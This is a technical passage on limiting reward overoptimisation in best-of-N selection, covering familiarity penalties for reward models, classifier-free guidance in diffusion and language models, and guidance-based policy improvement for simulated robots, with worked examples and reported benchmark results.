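$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \min_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r-d] \quad\text{over all } d \text{ with}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{d/\beta}\right]\le 1$$

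The worst permitted error is $d=\beta\log w$, where $w$ is the density ratio. It meets the limit exactly because $w$ averages 1 under the base distribution. The average error under π is β times the KL divergence. In the three-output example with β = 1, the errors are −0.92, 0 and 1.39. Subtracting them from the rewards of 0, 0.92 and 2.30 leaves 0.92 for every output. The exponential tilt spreads its probability so that all outputs have the same reward after the worst permitted error is subtracted.

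The guarantee depends on the limit on the errors. At β = 0.05, an overestimate of 1 contributes $e^{20}$ to the average, so the limit allows it in at most about two in a billion base outputs. The one-in-a-million error from earlier sections is far more common than that, and the tilt fails on it.

For the Wasserstein penalty, the corresponding limit is that the reward model's errors on two outputs may differ by at most β times the distance between those outputs. The reward model may be badly wrong about a whole region of similar answers, as long as its error changes gradually. This assumption is plausible for errors of content, but less so for the tricks of style and format that reward models are known to overrate, because these can change a score substantially while barely affecting the meaning.

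This theorem also covers a randomised version of the method, which is equivalent to picking a candidate at random and then switching to whichever candidate has the highest reward after subtracting β times its distance from the first pick. In the four-candidate example at β = 1, a random pick of any of the first three leads to the third, while the odd one is too far from the others for a switch. The randomised version therefore returns the third candidate 75% of the time and the odd one 25% of the time, whereas the deterministic score never returns the odd one. Ichihara and colleagues did not test whether real reward errors satisfy either limit.

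### Caution: predicting the reward model's features

Yu and colleagues look for unfamiliar answers inside the reward model. Their method, caution, uses the output of the reward model's tenth layer, a list of numbers $T(y)$ that describes an answer before the later layers turn it into a score. They train a second network, the predictor $P$, to produce the same numbers. Its training data are the base model's own answers to the GSM8K training problems, with no labels for correctness. The penalised reward is

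$$r(y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(y)-T(y)\rVert^2$$

The predictor should be accurate on answers like those it was trained on and less accurate on others. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the same prediction error with the opposite sign, as a "curiosity" reward that encourages an agent to reach unfamiliar situations.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and an OASST reward model. Yu and colleagues rescaled rewards and penalties to the same spread and gave the penalty a share λ of the total weight, so λ = 1 means selecting by the penalty alone. They tested on GSM8K, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The predictor saw only GSM8K answers in training. For each dataset, the table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512:

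| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost ten percentage points. A developer who had tuned N would have gained only 3.3 points, the difference between the peak accuracies with and without the penalty. The penalty also reduced the decline in accuracy at large N from 7.7 points to 1.5.

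The penalty alone did nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two datasets. So besides guarding against the reward model's mistakes, it selected answers better than the reward model did. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward to the penalty halved accuracy at N = 512. Yu and colleagues explain that on problems much harder than the reward model's training data, its scores depend on surface features that have little to do with correctness, while the penalty still favours familiar-looking answers.

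An answer looks familiar partly because of its format. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number after a row of hash signs. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer without the required ending first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer in the right format moved from 976th to first. They say that on easy problems most answers contain the right number, and the penalty helps by filtering out the badly formatted ones. The 1.7% score on BigBench-Hard also suggests that format matters. Many of its tasks offer only a few possible answers, so guessing would score far higher, and the reward model was probably selecting answers that the grader couldn't parse. The benefit may therefore be smaller on tasks without a strict answer format.

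The choice of features also matters. Random network distillation, an older method, trains the predictor to match a random-weight network rather than the reward model's layers. At λ = 0.8 on GSM8K, it reached 78.1% at the best N and 74.9% at N = 512, compared with 82.1% and 81.0% for caution. Selecting by reward alone gave 78.9% and 71.2%. Random features reduced the decline but also lowered the peak, which supports Yu and colleagues' view that useful features must reflect what matters for the task.

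Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but selection with them was less accurate, at 78.4% and 80.2% for N = 512, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the stronger networks also predict the features of unfamiliar answers well, which leaves little error to detect.

The theoretical case for the penalty uses a simplified linear model. Candidates are normally distributed vectors, and the true reward depends on only a few directions. The learned reward captures the effect of those directions correctly but also responds to other, spurious ones. If the relevant and spurious parts of the learned reward have equal variance, best-of-N achieves $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the best candidate's true reward at every N. With a suitable penalty on the spurious directions, the expected shortfall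 from the best candidate stays below a fixed limit as N grows, so this share approaches 100%.

The true reward never falls with N in this model, even without the penalty, so the theorem doesn't describe the overoptimisation seen in the experiments. The theorem also assumes that the predictor's training data contain no trace of the spurious directions. In the experiments, the training answers came from the same language model as the candidates and presumably shared their quirks.

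### Are limits on the whole distribution too conservative?

Yu and colleagues object that such limits hold back good unusual answers along with bad ones. Their main target is χ² regularisation, though they accept that it is optimal under its own assumption that the mean squared error is small. The best reply is that a developer who knows only this doesn't know which outputs the errors affect, so the method has to be careful with all of them. Caution adds a guess about where the errors are. If the guess is good, the developer can select more aggressively, but if it is bad, the developer loses the guarantee that χ² regularisation offers.

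The constructed example, where the top 1% of outputs by proxy reward are worthless, shows roughly how much a well-guessed penalty can help. Suppose the penalty moves 90% of the worthless outputs to the bottom of the ranking and leaves the rest, one in 1,000 of all outputs, at the top. The average true reward of best-of-N then peaks at 0.930, at N = 31, compared with 0.814 without the penalty and 0.859 for top-quantile selection, the best of the earlier methods in this example. The average still falls as N grows further, reaching 0.36 at N = 1,000, where 63% of the selected outputs are worthless ones that the penalty missed.

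False alarms do much less harm. If the same penalty also rules out a random tenth of the good outputs, the peak falls by only about 0.003, because a few extra draws compensate. False alarms would do more harm if they fell mainly on the best answers, which are often unfamiliar too. For instance, a penalty that ruled out every output with a true reward above 0.9 would keep the average true reward below 0.9 at any N.

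A developer can also use both kinds of restraint. Yu and colleagues combined caution with χ² regularisation, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson on GSM8K. With up to 512 samples, accuracy was about as stable as with caution alone, so the extra restraint brought no clear benefit and did no obvious harm. It would matter more for errors that the penalty cannot detect.

### Disagreement between reward models

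Developers can also find doubtful scores by training several reward models, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and seeing where the models disagree. They can then use the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the spread. Suppose three models score one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. Both averages are 2.0, but the lowest scores are 1.9 and 0.5, so the first answer ranks higher.

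Disagreement between reward models relates more directly to reward error than unfamiliarity does. An unusual answer keeps its score if all the models score it similarly. However, models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same mistakes, such as overrating padded answers, and their scores then differ little on the answers they misjudge. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), cited by Yu and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Yu and colleagues also consider several reward models too expensive for most developers, whereas caution needs only one reward model and a lightweight predictor.

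### Designing molecules and proteins

Researchers who design molecules or proteins from existing data face the same problem, often more severely. They train a network on a fixed set of designs with measured properties, such as how strongly each one binds to a target, and use it to predict the property of new designs. An optimiser then changes a design step by step to raise the prediction. Unlike best-of-N, which can only return samples from the base model, this search can move far from every known design, until the prediction is high but no longer reflects the real property.

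Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) build the penalty into the predictor in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. During training, they run the optimiser against the current network to find designs with high predicted scores. They then train the network to lower its predictions for those designs relative to designs in the dataset, while still fitting the measurements. Later searches find fewer false peaks because training has already lowered the predictions for many of the designs the optimiser would have chosen. The method needs no separate measure of familiarity, but it can also lower the prediction for a new design that really is better.

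A density penalty leaves the property predictor unchanged and adds a term for how probable a design is under a generative model of known molecules or proteins. This gives the same reward-plus-log-probability score as before. If all the designs are protein sequences of the same length, the score is no longer biased towards short outputs. However, the most probable sequences can still be atypical, and a strong penalty can favour sequences made up of the most common choice at each position. The weight is also harder to set than for a chatbot, because a designer usually wants something better than every known example, and staying close to the data may rule out such designs.

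## Classifier-free guidance: what the guided sampler does

The images a diffusion model ordinarily generates often follow the user's caption or class label only loosely. Classifier-free guidance, the standard remedy, exaggerates the effect of the caption or label at each step of generation.

### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, the developer adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to real images, and the network learns to predict the original from the noisy version. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeats a short step, usually dozens of times. In each step, the network predicts the clean image, and the sampler moves a little way towards that prediction and lowers the noise level.

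The prediction also gives the score function, which is the gradient of the log density with respect to the image. It points towards more probable images and has nothing to do with a reward. If σ² is the variance of the noise and $D(x)$ is the predicted clean image, then

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{D(x)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose an "image" is a single number and clean images follow a standard normal distribution. Adding noise with variance 1 gives noisy values with variance 2, so the score at $x$ = 3 is −3/2. The best prediction of the clean value is then 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

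A deterministic sampler, such as DDIM, follows a smooth path that depends only on the starting noise. A stochastic sampler, such as DDPM, follows the score twice as strongly and adds a little fresh noise at each step. Without guidance, and with exact scores and very small steps, both reproduce the distribution of the training images.

### Two predictions at every step

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to predict with and without a condition by replacing the class label with an empty one in a random share of the training examples. Shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well in their tests, and 50% did worse.

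During generation, the sampler runs the network twice at each step and combines the results:

$$s_\gamma(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,\bigl(s(x\mid y)-s(x)\bigr)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score without a condition, $s(x\mid y)$ is the score under condition $y$, and γ is the guidance scale. A scale of 0 ignores the condition, 1 gives the ordinary conditional model, and anything above 1 extrapolates beyond it. The same formula applies to the predicted clean images. If the condition raises the prediction in the one-number example from 1.5 to 1.67, a scale of 7 raises it to 2.67.

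Papers define the scale in different ways. Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$ that is zero for the conditional model, so γ = 1 + w. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) does the same, and *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) uses η for this weight. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (Ramanan and Rajagopalan, 2026) uses γ as defined here. All scales below are values of γ.

An older method, classifier guidance, adds the gradient of a separate image classifier to the score. The classifier must work on noisy images. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, explain that an overconfident classifier gives little help because its gradient vanishes once it is almost certain of the label, even if the image is still half-formed.

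Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which alters an image until a classifier mislabels it. Ho and Salimans therefore also worried that classifier guidance might score well on classifier-based quality measures partly by fooling the classifiers. Classifier-free guidance follows no classifier's gradient, but it still depends on the difference between two learned predictions, which can also be wrong.

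### The distribution that guidance aims for

By Bayes' rule, $p(x\mid y)$ equals $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)/p(y)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes $p(y)$, which does not depend on the image:

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla\log p(x)=\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$$

The difference between the two scores is therefore the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$, the log probability that an ideal classifier would give to condition $y$ for image $x$. Adding γ times this gradient to the base score gives the score of

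$$p_\gamma(x)\ \propto\ p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{\gamma} = p(x)\,e^{\gamma\log p(y\mid x)}$$

The distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^\gamma$ is an exponential tilt of the unconditional distribution $p(x)$, with $\log p(y\mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/\gamma$. At a guidance scale of $\gamma = 3$, the evidence for the condition is counted three times because the likelihood $p(y\mid x)$ is cubed.

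Scales above 1 weaken the implied KL penalty, so samples move further from the base distribution. The base score still restrains them, with a weight of 1 at every scale. In the equivalent formula $\gamma\,s(x\mid y)-(\gamma-1)\,s(x)$, the base score has an explicit weight of −(γ − 1), but the conditional score also contains one copy of it, so its total weight is γ − (γ − 1) = 1. *REPA-G* (Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) guides generation with features from a reference picture. It likewise describes the guidance term as steering the sample and the unconditional score as carrying it towards realistic images.

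The same algebra covers negative prompts, which describe what the user does not want. The sampler replaces the unconditional prediction with the negative prompt's prediction. The result still contains one copy of the base score, plus a push towards the wanted prompt and a push away from the unwanted one.

A Gaussian example shows the balance. Let the base distribution be N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $p(y\mid x)$ be proportional to a normal curve centred on 2 with variance 1. The score of the target is

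$$-x+\gamma\,(2-x)$$

The base pulls each sample towards 0 with the same strength at every scale, while the condition's pull towards 2 grows with γ. The result is a normal distribution with mean 2γ/(1 + γ) and variance 1/(1 + γ):

| γ | Mean | Variance | KL from the base | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 2.13 | 16 |

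Without the base score, the mean would be 2 at every scale. With it, the mean approaches 2 but never reaches it.

### Why the sampler misses this target

The derivation is valid for clean images, but the sampler spends nearly all its steps on noisy ones. To sample from the target distribution, it would need the score of that distribution after adding noise. Guidance instead adds noise to the unconditional and conditional distributions separately and combines their scores. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, stress that the two procedures differ and that much of the literature ignores this.

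Lu expresses the difference in terms of the factor that multiplies the base density at each noise level. For a noisy image $x_t$ that came from an unknown clean image $x_0$, the factors are

$$\text{exact: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y\mid x_0)^\gamma \mid x_t\bigr], \qquad \text{guided: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y\mid x_0)\mid x_t\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

The exact and guided factors are equal at γ = 1 but generally differ at other scales. Suppose noisy image A is equally likely to become a picture that fits the caption with probability 0.9 or one that fits with probability 0.1, while noisy image B will certainly become a picture that fits with probability 0.6. At γ = 3, the exact factor is 0.365 for A and 0.216 for B, so the target favours A because of its chance of becoming the picture with probability 0.9. The guided factor is 0.125 for A and 0.216 for B, so guidance favours B.

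The error also appears in a single step of the Gaussian example. At a noisy value of 3 and a noise variance of 1, the guided prediction at γ = 7 is 2.67, as before, whereas the best prediction for a value that came from the target is 1.89.

Bradley and Nakkiran solve the sampler's equations exactly for two normal distributions with the same mean. Their method also works here. If the scores are exact, the steps very small and the starting noise very strong, the stochastic sampler produces a normal distribution with

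$$\text{mean } 2\,(1-2^{-\gamma}), \qquad \text{variance } \frac{1-2^{1-2\gamma}}{2\gamma-1}$$

The deterministic sampler's variance is $2^{-\gamma}$, and its mean is

$$\gamma\,2^{(1-\gamma)/2}\int_0^1(1+v^2)^{(\gamma-1)/2}\,dv$$

At γ = 1 both samplers match the target. At higher scales both go too far:

| γ and sampler | Mean | Variance | KL from the base | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
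| 3, stochastic | 1.75 | 0.19 | 1.95 | 15 |
| 3, deterministic | 2 | 0.125 | 2.60 | 28 |
| 7, stochastic | 1.98 | 0.077 | 2.79 | 30 |
| 7, deterministic | 2.4 | 0.0078 | 4.81 | 206 |

At γ = 7, the deterministic sampler overshoots 2, the value that best fits the condition. Its average $\log p(y\mid x)$ is only 0.01 higher than the target's, but its KL divergence from the base is more than twice the target's. A tilt is guaranteed to give the highest average reward possible for its KL divergence, but this guarantee does not apply to the guided sampler.

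Bradley and Nakkiran also give an example in which the samplers' errors are not just a matter of scale. The base distribution has two well-separated clusters, one for each class. The target is then almost the same as the conditional distribution at any guidance scale above 1, because an image's class is already nearly certain. But at high noise the clusters overlap and guidance has a strong effect. Both samplers produce a shifted mean, and the deterministic sampler's distribution is also lopsided.

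Their main theorem shows that, in the limit of very small steps, each step of the stochastic guided sampler is equivalent to a deterministic denoising step for the ordinary conditional distribution, followed by a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves along a score and adds noise. The Langevin step, if repeated enough times at a fixed noise level, would sample from the noisy base multiplied by the noisy $p(y\mid x)$ raised to the power 2γ − 1. At a nominal scale of 7, it therefore corrects towards scale 13. This helps explain the narrow samples in the Gaussian example, where the stochastic sampler's variance of 0.077 is close to the exact target's variance of 0.071 at γ = 13.

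The theorem doesn't cover deterministic samplers, which are more common. Bradley and Nakkiran note that deterministic and stochastic samplers often give similar results in practice, but they leave the reason as an open question.

### Why guidance improves images

With exact scores, the sampler at γ = 1 reproduces the distribution of real images that match the condition, so guidance can only distort it. Bradley and Nakkiran separate two ways guidance could still improve images. People may prefer the distorted distribution, for example because the training data contain many cluttered photographs, or guidance may reduce the effect of the network's errors.

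*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for the second explanation. Training penalises a model heavily for missing any real image, so a network of limited size spreads its probability too widely and generates some broken images. The unconditional network has a harder task, so it spreads its probability even more widely. Moving a sample away from that network's predictions therefore also moves it away from regions that neither network has learned well. In the paper's two-dimensional test, guidance at γ = 4 removed the outliers but also left whole branches of the true distribution without samples.

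Bradley and Nakkiran built a small example with the same feature. The network's learned scores were accurate only near the main cluster, and guidance at γ = 3 concentrated the samples there, so learned and exact scores gave similar results. Moving away from the base can therefore make a generator's predictions more reliable, whereas optimising a learned reward tends to make the reward less reliable. The benefit is limited to errors that guidance happens to steer away from, so a higher scale isn't safer in general.

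### What a high scale costs

Ho and Salimans measured the effect of the scale on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images as two distributions, so it gets worse if the images look wrong or lack variety. The Inception score is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently. Lower is better for FID and higher is better for the Inception score:

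| γ | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 54 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 93 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 170 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 260 | 21.5 | 421 |

As in overoptimisation, one measure keeps improving while the other improves briefly and then gets worse. But FID is not the true reward, since a user who wants one attractive picture may not mind that other samples would look much the same. Karras and colleagues note that developers commonly use high guidance scales despite the drawbacks.

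Guidance visibly reduces variety. Ho and Salimans also saw saturated colours at γ = 4, and warned that reduced variety can harm groups that the data already underrepresent. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) found in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* that, with large text-to-image models, a high guidance scale pushed the results for each prompt towards a handful of "template images" with simplified layouts and unnatural colours.

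### Guidance only at middle noise levels

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute most of this harm to the early steps, when the image is still mostly noise and its overall layout is taking shape. They demonstrate this with a one-dimensional example that uses exact predictions, in which the conditional distribution has two peaks and guidance at γ = 6 almost eliminates one. Turning guidance off at high noise levels restores both peaks, while turning it off at low noise levels changes little but saves computation, because the sampler no longer needs the unconditional prediction there.

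They therefore set γ to 1 except in an interval of middle noise levels. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, the best settings compared as follows:

| Model | FID, guidance throughout | FID, limited interval | γ throughout | γ in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S (small) | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL (large) | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The large model needed guidance at only 6 of its 32 steps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tuned the interval for the same measure they report, which favours their method somewhat, but they tuned the scale of ordinary guidance too. All three models improved. A second measure, based on features from a different network, also improved, though its best interval lay at higher noise levels. Most of that gain came from greater variety, and the quality of individual images changed little.

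For Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, the settings were chosen by eye. Applying guidance at only half of the steps allowed a guidance scale of γ = 16 while keeping varied compositions and more natural colours, and it made sampling over 20% faster. Very large scales still oversaturated the colours.

In the Gaussian example, limiting guidance to an interval also brings the deterministic sampler closer to its target. If guidance at γ = 7 begins only when the noise variance has fallen to 1, the final mean is 1.86 and the variance is 0.044, compared with 2.4 and 0.0078 for guidance throughout. The KL divergence from the base is 2.82 instead of 4.81, still above the target's 2.13.

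### Autoguidance

Ordinary guidance both strengthens the condition and avoids poorly learned images, and a single scale controls both effects. Karras and colleagues separate them with autoguidance. They replace the unconditional network with a smaller or less trained version of the main one and give both networks the same condition. If $p_1$ is the main model's distribution and $p_0$ the weaker model's, the nominal target is

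$$p_1(x\mid y)\left(\frac{p_1(x\mid y)}{p_0(x\mid y)}\right)^{\gamma-1}$$

The extra factor favours images to which the better model assigns a higher probability than the weaker one does. Suppose the main model's conditional distribution in the Gaussian example is N(1, 0.5) and the weaker model's is N(1, 1). At γ = 3 the autoguidance target is N(1, 0.25). Ordinary guidance at the same scale gives the same variance but moves the mean to 1.5.

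Autoguidance therefore narrows the distribution without pushing it further towards the condition. This is useful if the main model was too spread out, as Karras and colleagues argue, but would remove real variety if the main model were exact.

Autoguidance achieved an FID of 1.01 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and 1.25 at 512 × 512, where it beat the 1.40 from a limited guidance interval. It also works for unconditional models, which ordinary guidance can't help because it needs both a conditional and an unconditional prediction.

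The weaker model has to make the same kinds of mistake as the main one, only larger. To test this, Karras and colleagues damaged a good model that had an FID of 2.56. Randomly switching off 5% of its internal units (dropout) worsened the FID to 4.98, and switching off 10% worsened it to 15.00. Guiding the less damaged version with the more damaged one at γ = 2.25 restored the FID to 2.55. This is good evidence that autoguidance can cancel a shared error, but the experimenters chose the error themselves. Separately trained networks also differ in random ways, and the difference in quality must be large enough to outweigh these random differences.

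Some later variants avoid training a second model. *In-situ Autoguidance* runs the main network once normally and once with dropout, and uses the second output as the weaker prediction. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) has the same aim as ordinary guidance but replaces the unconditional prediction with one for an unrelated condition, so it works with models that were always given the condition during training. It reports results that match those of ordinary guidance with the same sampling compute.

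### Guidance on a language model's logits

The same extrapolation works for text. A language model computes a logit for each possible next token, which is the token's log probability up to a constant. The developer runs the model once with the prompt and once without it, keeping the text generated so far in both cases, and combines the logits in the same way as the scores. The guided probability of token $a$ after text $h$ with prompt $y$ is then

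$$p_\gamma(a)\ \propto\ p(a\mid h)\left(\frac{p(a\mid h,y)}{p(a\mid h)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the prompt, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with it. At γ = 3 their weights are 0.864, 0.3 and 0.025, which normalise to probabilities of 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. The prompt raises the first token's probability and lowers the third's, and guidance amplifies both changes.

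Guidance can make a rare token likely, because the formula depends on ratios. Suppose a fourth token has a probability of one in a million without the prompt and one in 10,000 with it. Its ratio is 100, so its weight at γ = 3 is $10^{-6}\times100^3$ = 1, and it becomes the most likely token, at 46%. The model may estimate such small probabilities poorly, and a small absolute error in either one can change the ratio greatly. The developer can exclude such tokens by allowing only those that already have a reasonable probability with the prompt.

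Token-by-token guidance also fails to sample from the tilted distribution over whole outputs, for the same reason as in diffusion, with unfinished text in place of the noisy image. Suppose A and B from the earlier example are two equally likely first tokens that keep their earlier chances of leading to a finished text that fits the prompt. At γ = 3, sampling from the exact tilted distribution gives A as the first token 63% of the time, but guidance on the logits gives A only 37% of the time. Correcting this would require estimating how each partial text will turn out, as the value functions in KL-regularised sampling do.

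## Guiding a generative model towards high reward

The condition in classifier-free guidance is usually a caption or a class label, but it can also be a judgement of quality. If a developer labels some training examples as good and trains a network to predict with and without the label, guidance towards "good" aims for

$$p_\gamma(x)\ \propto\ p(x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

When the label's probability is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, the guided distribution is again an exponential tilt, with β = 1/γ, so a higher guidance scale γ means a weaker KL penalty in reward optimisation.

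### Guidance towards better-than-average actions

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robot control with a method called CFGRL. The method starts from a fixed dataset of a robot's actions in various states and a base policy that imitates those actions. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the base policy afterwards. $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the base policy's actions. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, measures how much better an action is than that average.

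Their theorem concerns policies of the form

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,f(A(s,a))$$

If $f$ is bounded, non-negative and non-decreasing, the expected return of $\pi$ is at least that of the base policy. Suppose the base policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their $Q$ values are 0, 1 and 2, so the average $Q$ value is 0.7. If $f$ is 1 for actions with a non-negative advantage and 0 for the rest, $\pi$ chooses the second action 60% of the time and the third 40%, which raises the average to 1.4.

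The proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality, by which the average product of two non-decreasing functions of the same quantity is at least the product of their averages. Within a state, both $Q$ and $f(A)$ are non-decreasing functions of $Q$. After rescaling $f$ to average 1 under the base policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[Q\,f(A)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[Q]\cdot 1 = V(s)$$

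Using the new policy for one action and then returning to the base policy therefore never lowers the expected return. The same argument applies at every later state, so following the new policy throughout never lowers it either.

Because $f^\gamma$ meets the same conditions as $f$, the guarantee holds at every guidance scale. A developer can train one network and adjust the scale afterwards, whereas most competing methods fix the optimisation strength during training.

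The theorem does not guarantee that return keeps rising with the scale. Suppose a robot can stop and earn 0.6, or continue to a second state where a good action earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. The base policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 in both states, so continuing is worth 0.5 and stopping has the higher advantage. With $f = e^{A}$, the expected return is 0.55 for the base policy, 0.75 at γ = 4 and 0.71 at γ = 10, and it approaches 0.6 as γ grows. At high scales the policy nearly always stops, although it would now nearly always succeed if it continued. This happens because the advantages, though exact, are calculated as if the base policy will make the later choices.

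The theorem also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and Frans and colleagues acknowledge that neither holds in practice. Their implementation also departs from the theory by labelling an action as good if its estimated advantage is zero or more. This makes $f$ either 0 or 1, so raising it to a positive power changes nothing and the ideal target is the same at every positive scale. The scale still affected their results, probably because guidance acts on noisy actions, whose chance of turning into good ones lies between 0 and 1.

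### Results on simulated robots

In these experiments, the policy is optimised for a learned estimate of value, while the reported success rate comes from the simulator, so success can serve as the true reward. Frans and colleagues gave CFGRL and its competitors the same learned value function. CFGRL had the highest success rate or tied for it on all eight manipulation tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, and its largest lead was 50.0% against 15.6%. It came first or tied for first on five of nine tasks from a second benchmark, OGBench. They ran each method with only four random seeds, and on one maze task CFGRL's success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

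A separate experiment conditioned the policy on a goal, which was a state the robot reached later in the recording, and so needed no value function. Ordinary imitation with this condition corresponds to γ = 1 and already multiplies the base policy by the probability that an action leads to the goal. Guidance at γ = 3 cubes that probability. Across 24 tasks, the average success rate rose from 16.6% to 22.2%, with gains on 17 tasks and losses on three. In a giant maze it rose from 4% to 30%, while in a maze with teleporters it fell from 46% to 41%. All tasks used the same scale, so tuning for each task cannot explain the gain.

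The success rate generally rose with the scale but sometimes fell beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues think the policy had then moved too far from the data. The drop alone cannot confirm this, since imperfect sampling or the stopping problem above could also cause it.

### Requesting too high an advantage

A good-or-bad label discards information about how good an action is. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) instead conditions the policy on a numerical advantage. Requesting an advantage higher than any in the training data is risky, because the network has to extrapolate and may produce a bad action.

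Even a familiar value does not make the policy maximise advantage. A policy conditioned on an advantage of 1 should produce actions with an advantage of about 1, and it avoids better actions as well as worse ones. Ordinary guidance strengthens this preference. If the training label $y$ is the advantage plus normal noise with variance σ², guidance towards $y$ multiplies an action's base probability by

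$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma\,(y-A)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Zhou and Levine's contrastive guidance uses two labels, a higher one $y_+$ and a lower one $y_-$. At each step it adds γ times the difference between the two conditional predictions to the base prediction. The squared advantages cancel, leaving the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma\,(y_+-y_-)}{\sigma^2}\,A\right)$$

up to a constant. This is an exponential tilt, so a better action always gains more. Take σ = 1 and actions with advantages 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary guidance towards 1 at γ = 2 multiplies their probabilities by factors in the ratio 0.37 : 1 : 0.37. Contrastive guidance with labels 1 and −1 at γ = 1 gives 1 : 7.4 : 54.6. As with ordinary guidance, the formula is exact for clean actions and only an approximation at the noisy steps.

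Zhou and Levine tested 20 OGBench tasks with varied, often inefficient recordings, and six OCBench tasks with near-expert demonstrations. When they conditioned the policy on a single high advantage, success fell sharply on all the demonstration tasks and on the longest OGBench puzzles. Demonstrations cover a narrow range of actions, so conditioning on a high advantage more easily pushes the policy outside that range. Contrastive guidance did much better on the demonstration tasks because its labels were only one standard deviation above and below the average. Too large a guidance scale still usually lowered success, because keeping the labels near the average does not limit how far guidance can push an action.

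The formula also poorly predicts how strong the guidance is. With the OGBench settings (σ = 0.1 and labels of 1 and −1), a scale of 1 implies 1/β = 200. An action one standard deviation better would gain a factor of $e^{200}$, which leaves practically no KL restraint. Yet changing σ made little difference to success, and even σ = 0, where the formula has no finite value, worked well. The trained network evidently does not reproduce the distribution in the theorem.

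One reason may be that such networks respond weakly to the requested advantage. In an earlier design, replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the training gradient. Zhou and Levine therefore train the conditional network to predict only a correction to the base policy. For each recorded action, they also add seven actions sampled from the base policy, each with its estimated advantage. Both changes made the network more responsive, but the added actions made training depend more on the critic, the network that estimates $Q$.

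The table compares average success rates for three kinds of guidance that used the same critic. QGF, the critic-gradient method, pushes actions in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest:

| Task group | CFGRL | Critic gradient (QGF) | Advantage guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, one cube | 84.9% | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| OGBench, two cubes | 1.2% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| OGBench, scene | 92.9% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
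| OGBench, 3 × 3 puzzle | 1.5% | 63.3% | 79.3% |
| OCBench, one block | 77.9% | 81.8% | 95.9% |
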